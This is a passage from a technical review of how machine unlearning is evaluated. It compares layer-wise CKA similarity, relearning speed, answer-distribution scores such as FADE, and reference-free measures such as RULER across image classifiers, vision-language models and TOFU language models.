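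Yong and colleagues also found that, in the first three stages, unlearning and retraining shifted the average activation in nearly unrelated directions (cosine close to zero), even though CKA was about 0.9. Retraining probably moves the average activation so little in these stages that the direction of the shift is mostly random. At the penultimate layer, the two shifts on the forget set pointed in much more similar directions. This layer-by-layer check used a single retrained model, so it is less reliable than the calibrated audit of the penultimate layer.

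The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple features such as edges, colours and textures, while the later layers respond to features that distinguish classes. CIFAR-10 without its airplanes still has 45,000 training images with edges and textures, so retraining produces much the same early features. All of these models also share starting weights, which probably adds to the similarity.

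Research on ordinary forgetting shows a similar pattern. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), a network learned one part of CIFAR-10 and then another, and its accuracy on the first part fell from 85 to 63 per cent. With a new output layer fitted to the frozen activations, accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points. In probes at each depth, the drop was concentrated in the top layers, while some early layers became more useful for the first task. Earlier CKA measurements had suggested some forgetting in the early layers too, and more severe forgetting at the top, but CKA can fall without any loss of usable information.

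### Vision transformers and the case against resemblance

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou report a fuller set of comparisons in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They used ViT-Small, in which every patch can use information from every other patch, and Swin-Tiny, which processes patches within small windows and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. Both designs started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the original and retrained models had the same starting weights.

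The forget set was 3,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, with 1,000 each of low, medium and high estimated memorisation. The CKA heatmaps cover two unlearning methods, fine-tuning (continued training on the retain set) and NegGrad+. For each layer, they show the similarity between each pair of the original, unlearned and retrained models.

All the pairs were very similar in the early layers and differed more in the later blocks and the final normalisation layer. The change was concentrated near the end in ViT-Small but came in stages in Swin-Tiny, consistent with its design, which merges patches step by step. Unlearned models were not necessarily more similar to the retrained model than the original model was.

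Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful unlearning does not require a model to reproduce the internal activations of a retrained one. They judge success by a score called ToW:

ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, on the forget set, the retain set and new test pictures. Gaps of 5, 1 and 2 percentage points give a score of 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.92. A second score, ToW-MIA, replaces forget accuracy with the share of forget-set pictures that a membership inference attack classifies as not in the training data. The table shows both scores for the two methods, applied to the low-, medium- and high-memorisation pictures in turn.

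| Model | ViT-Small: ToW | ViT-Small: ToW-MIA | Swin-Tiny: ToW | Swin-Tiny: ToW-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.619 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 0.586 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.975 | 0.902 |

The conclusion is correct if ToW defines success, but ToW depends only on how many pictures each model gets right. The retrained ViT-Small classified about 69 per cent of the forget set correctly. An unlearned model could match that figure while misclassifying entirely different pictures. Exactly one of the two models would then be right on about 62 per cent of the forget set. Because ToW allows this much disagreement in outputs, it can't show whether activations matter.

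The heatmaps also don't compare two models retrained with different seeds, so they don't show how much closer an unlearned model could have come to the retrained one.

The formal definition of unlearning is stricter than ToW because it also applies to sets of models defined by their activations. A method that always left a recognisable trace in the late layers would fail the definition, even with a perfect ToW score. However, the definition does not require an unlearned model to match any one retrained model layer by layer.

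### Why the last activations matter if training continues

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, give a practical reason to care about activations. They prove that two models with identical outputs can stop agreeing after a single further training step. Suppose a developer trains only the output layer, on one input xᵢ. The output for another input xⱼ then changes by

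−η · (h(xᵢ)·h(xⱼ)) · gᵢ

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for xᵢ. If the outputs match at the start, gᵢ is the same in both models. They therefore stay in agreement only if the dot products of their activations match too. These dot products are the entries of the table K used to calculate CKA, before centring. Adding up the squared disagreements over a step on each input, with step size and gradient divided out, gives exactly the squared difference between the two models' tables.

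In the two-entry example from Yong and colleagues' proof, the retrained model's activations for the two forget-set examples are (3, 1) and (0, 2), with a dot product of 2. The unlearned model's activations are (8, 6) and (5, 7), with a dot product of 82. If η times the gradient is 0.01, a step on the first example changes the output for the second by 0.02 in the retrained model and 0.82 in the unlearned one. Forget-set CKA does not detect this difference because it ignores the shift.

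Dolgova and colleagues tested the practical effect on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, after removing 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They froze each model's activations and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.3 per cent for the retrained model, 84.4 per cent after NegGrad+ and 75.5 per cent after training on random labels. Models that lacked more of the retrained models' main activation patterns on the flower pictures generally did worse. With SalUn, adding the missing patterns back recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random ones did not.

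However, resembling a retrained model on the flowers does not show that a model has forgotten anything. Influence unlearning reached 89.7 per cent on the flowers, closer to retraining than any other method, but still classified every forget-set picture correctly.

Dolgova and colleagues also show why unlearning may fail to reach the retrained model's late layers. In a simplified example, a shortcut predicts the label for all the data, while a more complicated pattern predicts the correct label in the retain set and the opposite label in the forget set. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, its examples carry the pattern 99 times as strongly, so the two sets' effects cancel and the original model learns only the shortcut. Retraining without that 1 per cent makes the pattern dominant. An unlearned model would therefore have to learn a pattern that the original never learned, and training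 on random labels never produces the right balance. The example is contrived, but in the ViT-Tiny experiments retraining also added about as much as it removed.

The proof concerns the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the output layer. It therefore supports checking resemblance at that layer if someone may later train a new output layer. It does not show that earlier layers must match too. If users can only send inputs and receive outputs, a difference that never affects the outputs matters much less.

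### Late changes in vision-language models

Balaji and colleagues found changes concentrated in the late layers of models that accept both text and pictures. They made LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS each unlearn harmful text in one experiment and harmful pictures in another. They then compared each unlearned model with the original on harmful and safe text and pictures.

CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, most sharply for harmful inputs of the kind used in unlearning. In InstructBLIP the fall was deepest and began earliest, at around layer 20. The weights also changed most in late layers, from 24 to 31. But the activations at one layer depend on every layer before it, so a low CKA near the end does not prove that the important change happened there.

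In five of the six combinations of model and experiment, a lower CKA on the input type not used in unlearning was associated with better protection against attacks of that type. The exception was LLaVA's text unlearning, which cut the success rate of picture attacks from 86 to 1 per cent even though the CKA was 0.95.

That change in behaviour was less complete than the figures suggest, because they come from one collection of pictures with harmful requests written in them. When Balaji and colleagues tried 90 new pictures in more varied styles, LLaVA's answers contained no standard refusal phrase 69 per cent of the time. Some of those answers may have been useless, since a safety classifier judged only 16 per cent to be harmful. The results still fit the high CKA, because they suggest that unlearning taught LLaVA to refuse certain kinds of picture without much changing how it processes them.

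Ordinary fine-tuning can also lower CKA in late layers, so a fall there isn't specific to unlearning. *SliceFine* (2025) compared language models before and after fine-tuning on several tasks. On two tasks that test whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, CKA stayed high even in the last layer. On sentiment and grammar tasks, it fell in the upper layers as training was allowed to change more of the model.

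### Averaging and weighting layers

Researchers often reduce per-layer results to one number, as Xu and colleagues do when they average their PCA distance over all layers. An average can hide a large change in a few layers. If CKA is 1 in the first 28 layers of a 32-layer model and 0.6 in the last four, the average is 0.95. When a distance has no upper limit, a single layer can instead dominate the average. If 31 layers move by 0.5 and one moves by 100, the average is 3.6, which is far from the value for any layer.

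Giving more weight to deeper layers reduces the first problem. Lee and colleagues do this when training with Erase at the Core, using weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 at four depths. The same weights could be used for evaluation. The table applies them to figures close to those for ResNet-18, with an assumed CKA of 0.92 between retrained models in the first three stages.

| Compared with a retrained model | Stages 1–3, each | Penultimate layer | Plain average | Weighted average |
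|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Another retrained model | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Averaging the layers equally gives a gap about a third the size of the one at the penultimate layer, and weighting them increases it only slightly. Expressing each layer's score as a share of that layer's gap instead would make a chance difference of 0.02 look like complete success in the first three stages. It is better to average only the layers where the gap is larger than the normal variation between retrained models.

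Layer weights can also come from tests of what each layer does, as in the patching score. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing a layer tended to affect a model's loss most when that layer had a low average CKA with the model's other layers. The pattern was similar across datasets but differed between models. Average CKA may therefore help identify important layers with less computation than such tests. However, a layer that is important in general need not be where a model stores a particular fact.

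Giving more weight to the layers that hold the forgotten knowledge works well for testing whether that knowledge remains. It works less well for testing whether the unlearned model resembles the retrained one, because unlearning can leave new traces in layers where the original and retrained models agree. A weighted score would largely ignore those traces, so a test of resemblance should report similarity at every layer.

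### Which token to compare

In a language model, the researcher also has to choose which token positions to use. Khan and colleagues average over all positions, Xiang and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, and the patching score uses the positions that predict the fact.

Averaging over positions can dilute a difference. If a question and its answer have 30 tokens and only three positions predict the author's name, a change confined to those three is a tenth as large in the average. Treating every token as a separate input keeps the change at full size, but common words then make up most of the comparison.

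At the last token of the prompt, a model trained to say "I don't know" is about to produce a refusal and a retain model is about to produce a guess, so their activations may differ even if neither can recall the fact. That position is better for comparing how the models respond to a question. To test whether they can still recall the fact, it is better for the researcher to supply the opening of the answer and compare activations just before the fact.

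Token positions also have to correspond across models. If each model generates its own answer, the tenth token may be part of a name in one and part of an apology in another. Giving every model the same text avoids this.

### Methods that act on one layer

The choice of layer has the greatest effect when an unlearning method targets a single layer. POUR-P changes only the penultimate activations, so every earlier layer is identical to the original model's. Yong and colleagues left POUR-P out of their layer check for this reason. At the penultimate layer, POUR-P's forget-set CKA with retrained models was slightly higher than the original model's, but one layer earlier the two scores would be identical.

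RMU targets one intermediate layer. Suppose it targets layer 7, and training changes only the weights of layers 5 to 7. Layers 1 to 4 then produce the same representations as in the original model, while those at layer 7 may resemble neither the original's nor a retain model's. The later layers keep their old weights but receive disrupted inputs. Comparing the models only at layer 4 would suggest that RMU had done nothing, while comparing them only at layer 7 would suggest that it had changed the model drastically.

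A good score at the targeted layer is weak evidence without scores from other depths. Erase at the Core acts at several depths. Lee and colleagues measured CKA between the unlearned and original models at three points in the last stage of ResNet-50. CKA fell at all three, so the change was not confined to the final activations.

### What to report with a similarity score

A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing which layer it comes from, and scores for every layer are more informative than a single score. A researcher who wants a single verdict should choose the layer before seeing the results. If a test wrongly flags a retrained model 5 per cent of the time at each of 32 layers, and the layers are independent, it will flag at least one layer 81 per cent of the time. Real layers are related, so the true figure is lower, but choosing the layer with the most striking result would still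 exaggerate the difference.

For language models, the report should also give the token positions, whether it averages over them, and whether the models read a fixed answer or wrote their own. It should describe the inputs, including their number and whether they come from the forget set, the retain set or elsewhere. In the flower experiment, a model that had forgotten nothing looked very similar to the retrained model because the inputs had little to do with the forget set.

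Each layer also needs its own baselines: the similarity between the original and a retrained model, and the similarity between retrained models with different seeds. *AI Engram* uses the similarity between retrained models as a realistic upper limit. It also compares original and retrained models across seeds, so that a shared seed doesn't inflate their similarity. Baselines from one dataset can't be used for another. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, the penultimate-layer CKA between the original and retrained models on forgotten classes was 0.86 for ImageNet but 0.73 for CIFAR-100.

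## Do unlearned models answer and relearn like models that never knew?

An unlearned model can have different activations from a model never trained on the forgotten data and still behave the same way. Researchers compare behaviour by training both models on some of the forgotten material to see which learns it faster, or by asking both about that material to see whether their answers differ. Unlearned models usually differ from never-exposed ones on both tests, but the size of the difference in activations predicts their behaviour poorly.

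### Relearning with a control

A never-exposed model can also learn the forgotten material when trained on it, so relearning experiments like those of Xu and colleagues need one as a control. Researchers can then measure how much time the unlearned model saves. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described the same effect in human memory: people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. The saving is

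1 − (training the unlearned model needs) / (training the never-exposed model needs)

If the unlearned model needs 10 rounds of training and the never-exposed model needs 40, the saving is 75 per cent. If the unlearned model had become like the never-exposed one, the saving would be zero. A negative saving means the unlearned model learns more slowly than the never-exposed one, so the two still differ.

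### Five pictures of airplanes

Yong and colleagues ran this test on their CIFAR-10 classifiers. They fine-tuned each model on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs, or passes through the training pictures, it needed to recognise 90 per cent of new airplanes.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other nine classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
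| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

In the runs that succeeded, SSD saved between 20 and 48 per cent of the epochs and POUR-D about two-thirds.

The last column matters as much as the speed, because a model trained only on airplanes can reach 90 per cent by calling everything an airplane. SCRUB's model presumably did so, since it got every other picture wrong. Its four or five epochs are therefore weak evidence of what it remembered. The retrained models also lost much of their accuracy on the other classes. SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes while still classifying nearly four in five of the other pictures correctly, so they had probably kept features that distinguish airplanes from everything else. The linear probes support this, since they separated airplanes more easily in these two models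 than in a retrained one.

Leaving SCRUB aside, the models most like the retrained ones recovered fastest. POUR-D had the highest forget-set CKA with the retrained models and recovered fastest, SSD was second on both, and the amnesiac method had by far the lowest CKA and never recovered. If distance from retraining measured how much knowledge survived, the order should have been the reverse. A low CKA can mean that a model is still much like the original, which should help it relearn, or that unlearning has scrambled its activations, which may hinder relearning.

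The amnesiac result probably isn't a sign of ignorance either. If each run independently had the retrained models' 70 per cent chance of success, all three would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. The method had trained the model to give airplanes other labels, and five pictures may not have been enough to undo that. But so few runs on one class of one dataset can't establish a general rule.

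### Traces that speed up relearning

Research on ordinary forgetting links activations to relearning more directly. *Lost but not erased* trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another. Their accuracy on the first language soon fell to 25.9 per cent, almost the same as the 25.4 per cent they scored on shuffled audio. Their activations remained somewhat similar to those of models trained on the first language, mainly in the lowest four of 12 layers. When training on the first language resumed, they learned it 14 per cent faster than models that had never been trained on it.

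The researchers then replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had no early exposure to the language, and a significant part of the advantage disappeared. The trace in those layers had therefore helped the model relearn. The same swap between an unlearned model and a retain model would test whether a mismatch in their activations matters.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned sequences built from a hierarchy of rules and were then fine-tuned on sequences that left out half of the rules. At first the networks stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them, and retraining restored many of them much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. After much longer fine-tuning, the networks had also lost their representations of the deleted rules and most of this speed advantage. At three levels of the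 hierarchy, they then relearned the rules more slowly than a network starting from scratch.

A network trained only on the remaining rules would be closer to a never-exposed model than the random-weight control, which lacks those rules as well as the deleted ones. But the networks fine-tuned longest also knew the remaining rules and gained little advantage from them, so that knowledge probably doesn't explain the faster relearning seen earlier.

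### Relearning on TOFU

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, briefly fine-tuned unlearned models and TOFU's retain models in the same way, on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows extraction strength for the forgotten answers (higher means easier to extract) in Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over TOFU's three forget sets. FRP is a method Chen and colleagues propose.

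| Model | Before | After retain set | After forget set | After both | General performance before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

Before the extra training, the RMU model's scores were very close to the retain model's. After training on both sets, its extraction strength was 0.755, compared with 0.082 for the retain model. The training was too brief to teach the retain model much about the missing authors, so most of the information the RMU model recovered must have survived unlearning.

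The retain set contains none of the forgotten facts, yet training on it nearly tripled the score after gradient ascent. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether further training would bring back the authors' full names. One training set had other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the other had questions about the full names of different authors.

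After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored no names, even though the questions contained those names. Training on questions about different authors restored them within a few steps. Those questions never mention the restored names, so the names must have remained in the model after unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Training on the same phrases with other names let the model produce the forgotten names again. When they varied the wording of the forget-set questions before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to keep the names from returning.

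### The forget–retain alignment gap

Chen and colleagues wanted to predict how well a model would resist relearning without running the training. Their measure, the forget–retain alignment gap, is based on which weights unlearning changed, and it uses activations to determine which weights matter.

Let W be a layer's original weights, and let Wᵢⱼ connect input j to output i. For each input, compute the overall size of its activations on a sample of forget-set text, fⱼ, and on a sample of retain-set text, rⱼ. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

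forget importance: Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · fⱼ / rⱼ

retain importance: Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · rⱼ / fⱼ

(A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) If D is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the gap is

gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

For example, suppose there are two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is twice as active on forget-set text as on retain-set text, and the second's is half as active. Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Changing both equally gives a gap of zero, however large the change, even though the plain distance between the old and new weights grows with the change.

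The reasoning is that ordinary training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input. If an input is almost inactive on retain-set text, training on that text will hardly change the weight, so unlearning's change to it will last. Forget-set examples activate the input again, so including them in the training data weakens this protection.

FRP applies the same idea by zeroing the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. It came closest to the retain model after relearning on both sets. However, its general performance was much lower before relearning (0.499 against 0.658), so it had lost abilities that a model never trained on the forget set would have.

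Across 30 models that still worked reasonably well, the rank correlation between the gap and the rise in extraction strength after training on both sets was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for plain distance. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The gap predicts resistance better than distance, mainly because it separates methods that change selected weights from those that change nearly all of them.

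The measure is much less useful for ranking the usual methods. Among gradient ascent, gradient ascent with retain-set training, NPO and RMU, a larger gap goes with more recovery on average in both model sizes, which is the opposite of what it should indicate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure distinguishes such methods only coarsely. It also compares the unlearned model with the original, so a large gap shows that the changes were selective but not that the unlearned model resembles the retain model.

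### More resistant than a model that never saw the data

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran a controlled relearning test on variational autoencoders, a type of network that generates images from random numbers. They removed the digit 1 from a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), and male faces from a model trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA). They then trained each unlearned model, and a retrained one, on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, and measured how much the share of forgotten images rose in each model's output.

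On the digits, the unlearned models that still generated recognisable images gained only 26 to 29 per cent as much as the retrained model. On the faces, they gained 33 to 53 per cent more than it did. Both results include UNO, which trains on the retain set while keeping the gradients for the retain and forget sets close to perpendicular. The same method can therefore leave a model more resistant to relearning than the retrained model in one setting and less resistant in another. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

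Mandal and Gottwald take the slow relearning on digits as a sign of successful unlearning. It is a good result if the aim is to stop the digit from coming back, but a model that learns to draw a 1 at about a quarter of the normal rate does not behave like one that has never seen a 1. Plain gradient ascent produced the greatest resistance to relearning, with no gain at all, because it had destroyed the model's ability to generate digits.

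### Plausible wrong answers

A TOFU retain model usually makes up an answer when asked about a fictitious author who was left out of its training data. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests other models by measuring how much probability they assign to one retain model's ten most likely answers to a question about such an author.

The table shows four of the answers to a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, with the published log-probabilities converted to probabilities. Retain models B and C differ from A only in their random seeds. DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal, as IdkDPO does.

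| Answer | Retain A | Retain B | Retain C | After DPO | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 80 billion |
| A professional photographer | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 120 billion |
| A dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 180 billion |

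The retain models differ on some guesses. Model A gives "dietitian" more than 1,000 times the probability that model C does, but even model C gives it a far higher probability than either unlearned model does. All three retain models spread their guesses over similar professions.

The unlearned models' own answers were just as improbable under a retain model. Gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and NPO produced rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. DPO's most likely answer was that its understanding did not cover the subject. A retain model rarely refuses like this, because it was not trained to treat this author differently from the others. DPO's next two answers gave the father's job as civil engineer, which was not among the retain model's ten most likely guesses. This may be a remnant of the forgotten fact.

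Cho and colleagues turn the comparison into a score called FADE. Let p be the retain model's probabilities for complete answers to a question, and q the unlearned model's:

FADE = average of log(p/q) over the retain model's answers + average of log(q/p) over the unlearned model's answers

They estimate each average from 100 sampled answers per question. A score of zero means that the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose there are only three possible answers:

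| | Dermatologist | Photographer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Retain model, another seed | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Unlearned model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The score is about 0.04 between the two retain models and 8.3 between the first retain model and the unlearned one. The unlearned model reveals nothing in this example, but it is easy to distinguish from a model that never learned the answer.

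On TOFU, none of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested came close to the score that retain models normally get when compared with each other. Gradient ascent moved further away as unlearning continued. One method looked nearly perfect on TOFU's own forget quality measure but was still far from the retain model when measured by FADE.

This is partly because forget quality depends on which answers the test uses. On TOFU's smallest forget set, gradient ascent raised the logarithm of the p-value from −20.7 to −5.0 when the test used paraphrased answers. This looked like an improvement, but the model still recited some original answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, the value was −31.

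FADE tests resemblance well, but it doesn't reliably show whether knowledge remains, because a model that always refuses gets a high (bad) score whether it has lost the facts or is only withholding them. A developer may also prefer that a model refuse rather than confidently make up facts about a real person, and would then have no reason to aim for a low score.

The same pattern appeared in image generators. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in many artistic styles, and trained retain models without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retain models all produced the same wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. Two of the unlearning methods produced pictures with hardly any style. FADE was below 2 between retain models. Measured against the retain model, it was 84 to 108 for the original model and 149 to 342 after unlearning,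 so every method moved the model further from the retain model.

### Detecting that a model has been unlearned

If an image model responds to a request for Van Gogh with a picture that has no style, this can reveal that someone removed Van Gogh from the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect unlearning in language models with more than 90 per cent accuracy, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material. Detection was easier in larger models.

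Chen, Pal and colleagues trained the classifier on either the written answers or the activations just before the output scores. The models had unlearned dangerous knowledge through RMU or NPO. The unrelated prompts included questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The activations gave the clearer signal. In Yi-34B, the effect of RMU was visible at layer 13, but not always along the main direction of variation in the last layer.

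These experiments compare unlearned models with the originals, so they do not show that a classifier could tell an unlearned model from a retain model, which was never trained on the forgotten data. A retain model also differs from the original, and a classifier might detect that difference too. However, classifiers trained to detect RMU in one language model generally also worked on others, which suggests that they detect an effect of RMU and not just any difference between two versions of a model.

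To test this directly, researchers could train the classifier on several unlearned models and several retain models with different seeds, then evaluate it on other models of both kinds. If it did no better than chance, that would be broader evidence of resemblance than any single similarity score.

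## What can be measured when no never-exposed model exists?

The developer of a large deployed model cannot practically retrain it for every deletion request, but does have the original model, the unlearned model, the forget set and usually some retained and some new data. Several tests need little more than these, but some agree much more closely than others with a comparison against a retrained model.

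### Similarity to the original model

Le and colleagues' Representation Unlearning Score has a version that uses the original model as the reference. If a and b are the unlearned model's CKA with the original on the forget set and the retain set, the score is

2(1 − a)b / ((1 − a) + b)

Le and colleagues computed both this version and the one based on a retrained model for eight unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results. The FCS method, like fine-tuning, uses the retain set.

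| Model | Score using the original | Score using a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| FCS | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the two versions show a similar trend. That is fair for the six methods that use only the forget set, where the rank correlation between the versions is about 0.76. The correlation drops to about 0.27 when fine-tuning and FCS are included. FCS ranks last of the eight methods on one version and second on the other.

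Gradient ascent shows a more serious problem. It scores 0.29 when compared with a retrained model, which is worse than the original model's 0.42 before any unlearning. Yet it scores 0.79 when compared with the original model, close to the retrained model's 0.84.

This happens because the score counts any change to the forget-set activations as forgetting, even if it is only damage. UNSIR is an extreme case. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced retain accuracy to 27.6 per cent, and its forget-set CKA with retrained models was 0.017. Such scrambled activations probably have just as little in common with the original model's, so the forgetting part of the score, 1 − a, would be nearly perfect. The retain-set part would probably be poor, because UNSIR damaged the retain-set activations almost as badly.

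That safeguard fails if the damage is confined to the forget set. The amnesiac method had a CKA with retrained models of 0.087 on the forget set and 0.786 on the retain set. If its similarity to the original model was about the same, it would score 0.84 on the version of the score that uses the original. A retrained model in the same experiment would score only 0.58, because its forget-set CKA with the original is higher, at 0.58. The target is therefore the retrained model's score, which the developer does not know.

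### Using retained records as a control

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) also compares the unlearned model with the original, but checks whether the change is specific to the forget set. It measures four changes in each record's activation vector: its most active entries, its direction, its nearest neighbours among reference examples, and its closeness to examples of the record's class. It then subtracts the average change for an equal number of retained records.

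To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the test repeatedly shuffles which records count as forgotten. Each of the four differences is measured relative to its chance variation. The model passes if the second-largest is larger than shuffling would usually produce, so at least two of the differences must be unusually large. On image classifiers, the average accuracy was 98.9 per cent for requests to remove a class and 94.9 per cent for requests to remove individual records.

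The control rules out a change that affects all inputs equally, such as random noise in the weights. However, Zhou and colleagues test whether a targeted change occurred, not whether it made the model more like a retrained one. So the amnesiac method's damage to the airplane activations would presumably pass their test.

### RULER's comparison with a retrained model

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) propose two main measures: M2, which needs a retrained model, and M4, which does not. They applied both to the same models. They avoided CKA because it summarises a whole set of inputs, while a deletion request may concern only a few records.

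M2 starts from the cosine similarity between a record's penultimate activations in the unlearned model and in the retrained one:

M2 = average similarity over the forget set − median similarity over the retain set

A value of zero means the forgotten records match the retrained model as well as the retained records do. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a trace of the forgotten data. They trained the original and retrained models from the same random seed to keep the entries of the activation vectors aligned. The average similarity between such pairs was 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained models with different seeds.

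The main experiments used ten tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records, and a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Cosma and Finke removed a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the records and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. On average, the unlearned models passed the usual output tests, with membership inference close to chance and accuracy maintained on retained and new data.

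| Method | M2, 1% removed | M2, 5% | M2, 10% | M4, 1% removed | M4, 5% | M4, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.0008 | −0.0010 | −0.0017 | 0.533 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| NegGrad+ | −0.0047 | −0.0020 | −0.0017 | 0.532 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.0011 | −0.0013 | −0.0021 | 0.538 | 0.522 | 0.506 |
| SCRUB | −0.0012 | −0.0012 | −0.0021 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.506 |

M2 was negative in all 12 cases and significantly so in ten. It was also negative for a fifth method, Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. Cosma and Finke conclude that the traces come from the task of unlearning rather than from any one method.

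The differences are tiny, though, and may come from the formula, since M2 subtracts the retain set's median from the forget set's average. Suppose both sets have similarities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.987. The average is 0.996 and the median is 0.998, so M2 is −0.002 even though the similarities are identical. When Cosma and Finke used the average for both sets, only three of the 12 cases remained significant and five changed sign. They prefer the median for the retain set because a few poorly matched records pull its average down, but the forget set may contain such records too.

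M2 values for pairs of retrained models were centred on zero. But the models in each pair had different seeds, so their similarities were much lower, and this check may not reveal a bias that appears when nearly all similarities are close to 1.

M2 also depends on an unusual way of training. The main experiments used the whole dataset at every step. When Cosma and Finke trained on small random batches, as most developers do, M2 became positive for three of the four methods and was not significant for NegGrad+. They recommend M2 for audits, but not for individual requests or very large models.

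### RULER's measure for the unlearned model alone

M4 needs only the unlearned model, the forgotten data and the retained data. For each forgotten record, it finds the retained record with the most similar activations. It then calculates the share of retained records whose similarity to their own nearest retained neighbour is equal or lower. If four retained records have nearest-neighbour similarities of 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99, a forgotten record with a similarity of 0.95 scores 2/4 = 0.5, and one with a similarity of 0.97 scores 3/4 = 0.75.

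The result is the average over the forget set. Cosma and Finke treat 0.5 as the target. They interpret higher values as leftover memorisation and lower values as a sign that unlearning pushed the records too far away.

On the tabular data, M4 was slightly above 0.5 in all 12 cases, but never significantly. About 89 per cent of the variation came from differences between datasets, with Breast Cancer, for example, scoring about 0.60. Within each dataset, the retrained models scored about the same as the unlearned ones. A score of 0.60 can therefore be normal for a model that never saw the records, but the developer needs a retrained model to know that. With 12 or fewer forgotten records, the score also varied considerably depending on which records were forgotten.

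M4 changed much more in image classifiers. For ResNet-18 on three datasets, it fell from close to 0.5 before unlearning to between 0.03 and 0.16 after NegGrad+ and between 0.11 and 0.37 after SCRUB. These drops suggest that unlearning disturbed the activations, but a model retrained without the forgotten data may also score below 0.5, because classifiers often cluster the pictures they trained on more tightly than new ones. Cosma and Finke do not report retrained models' scores for these experiments.

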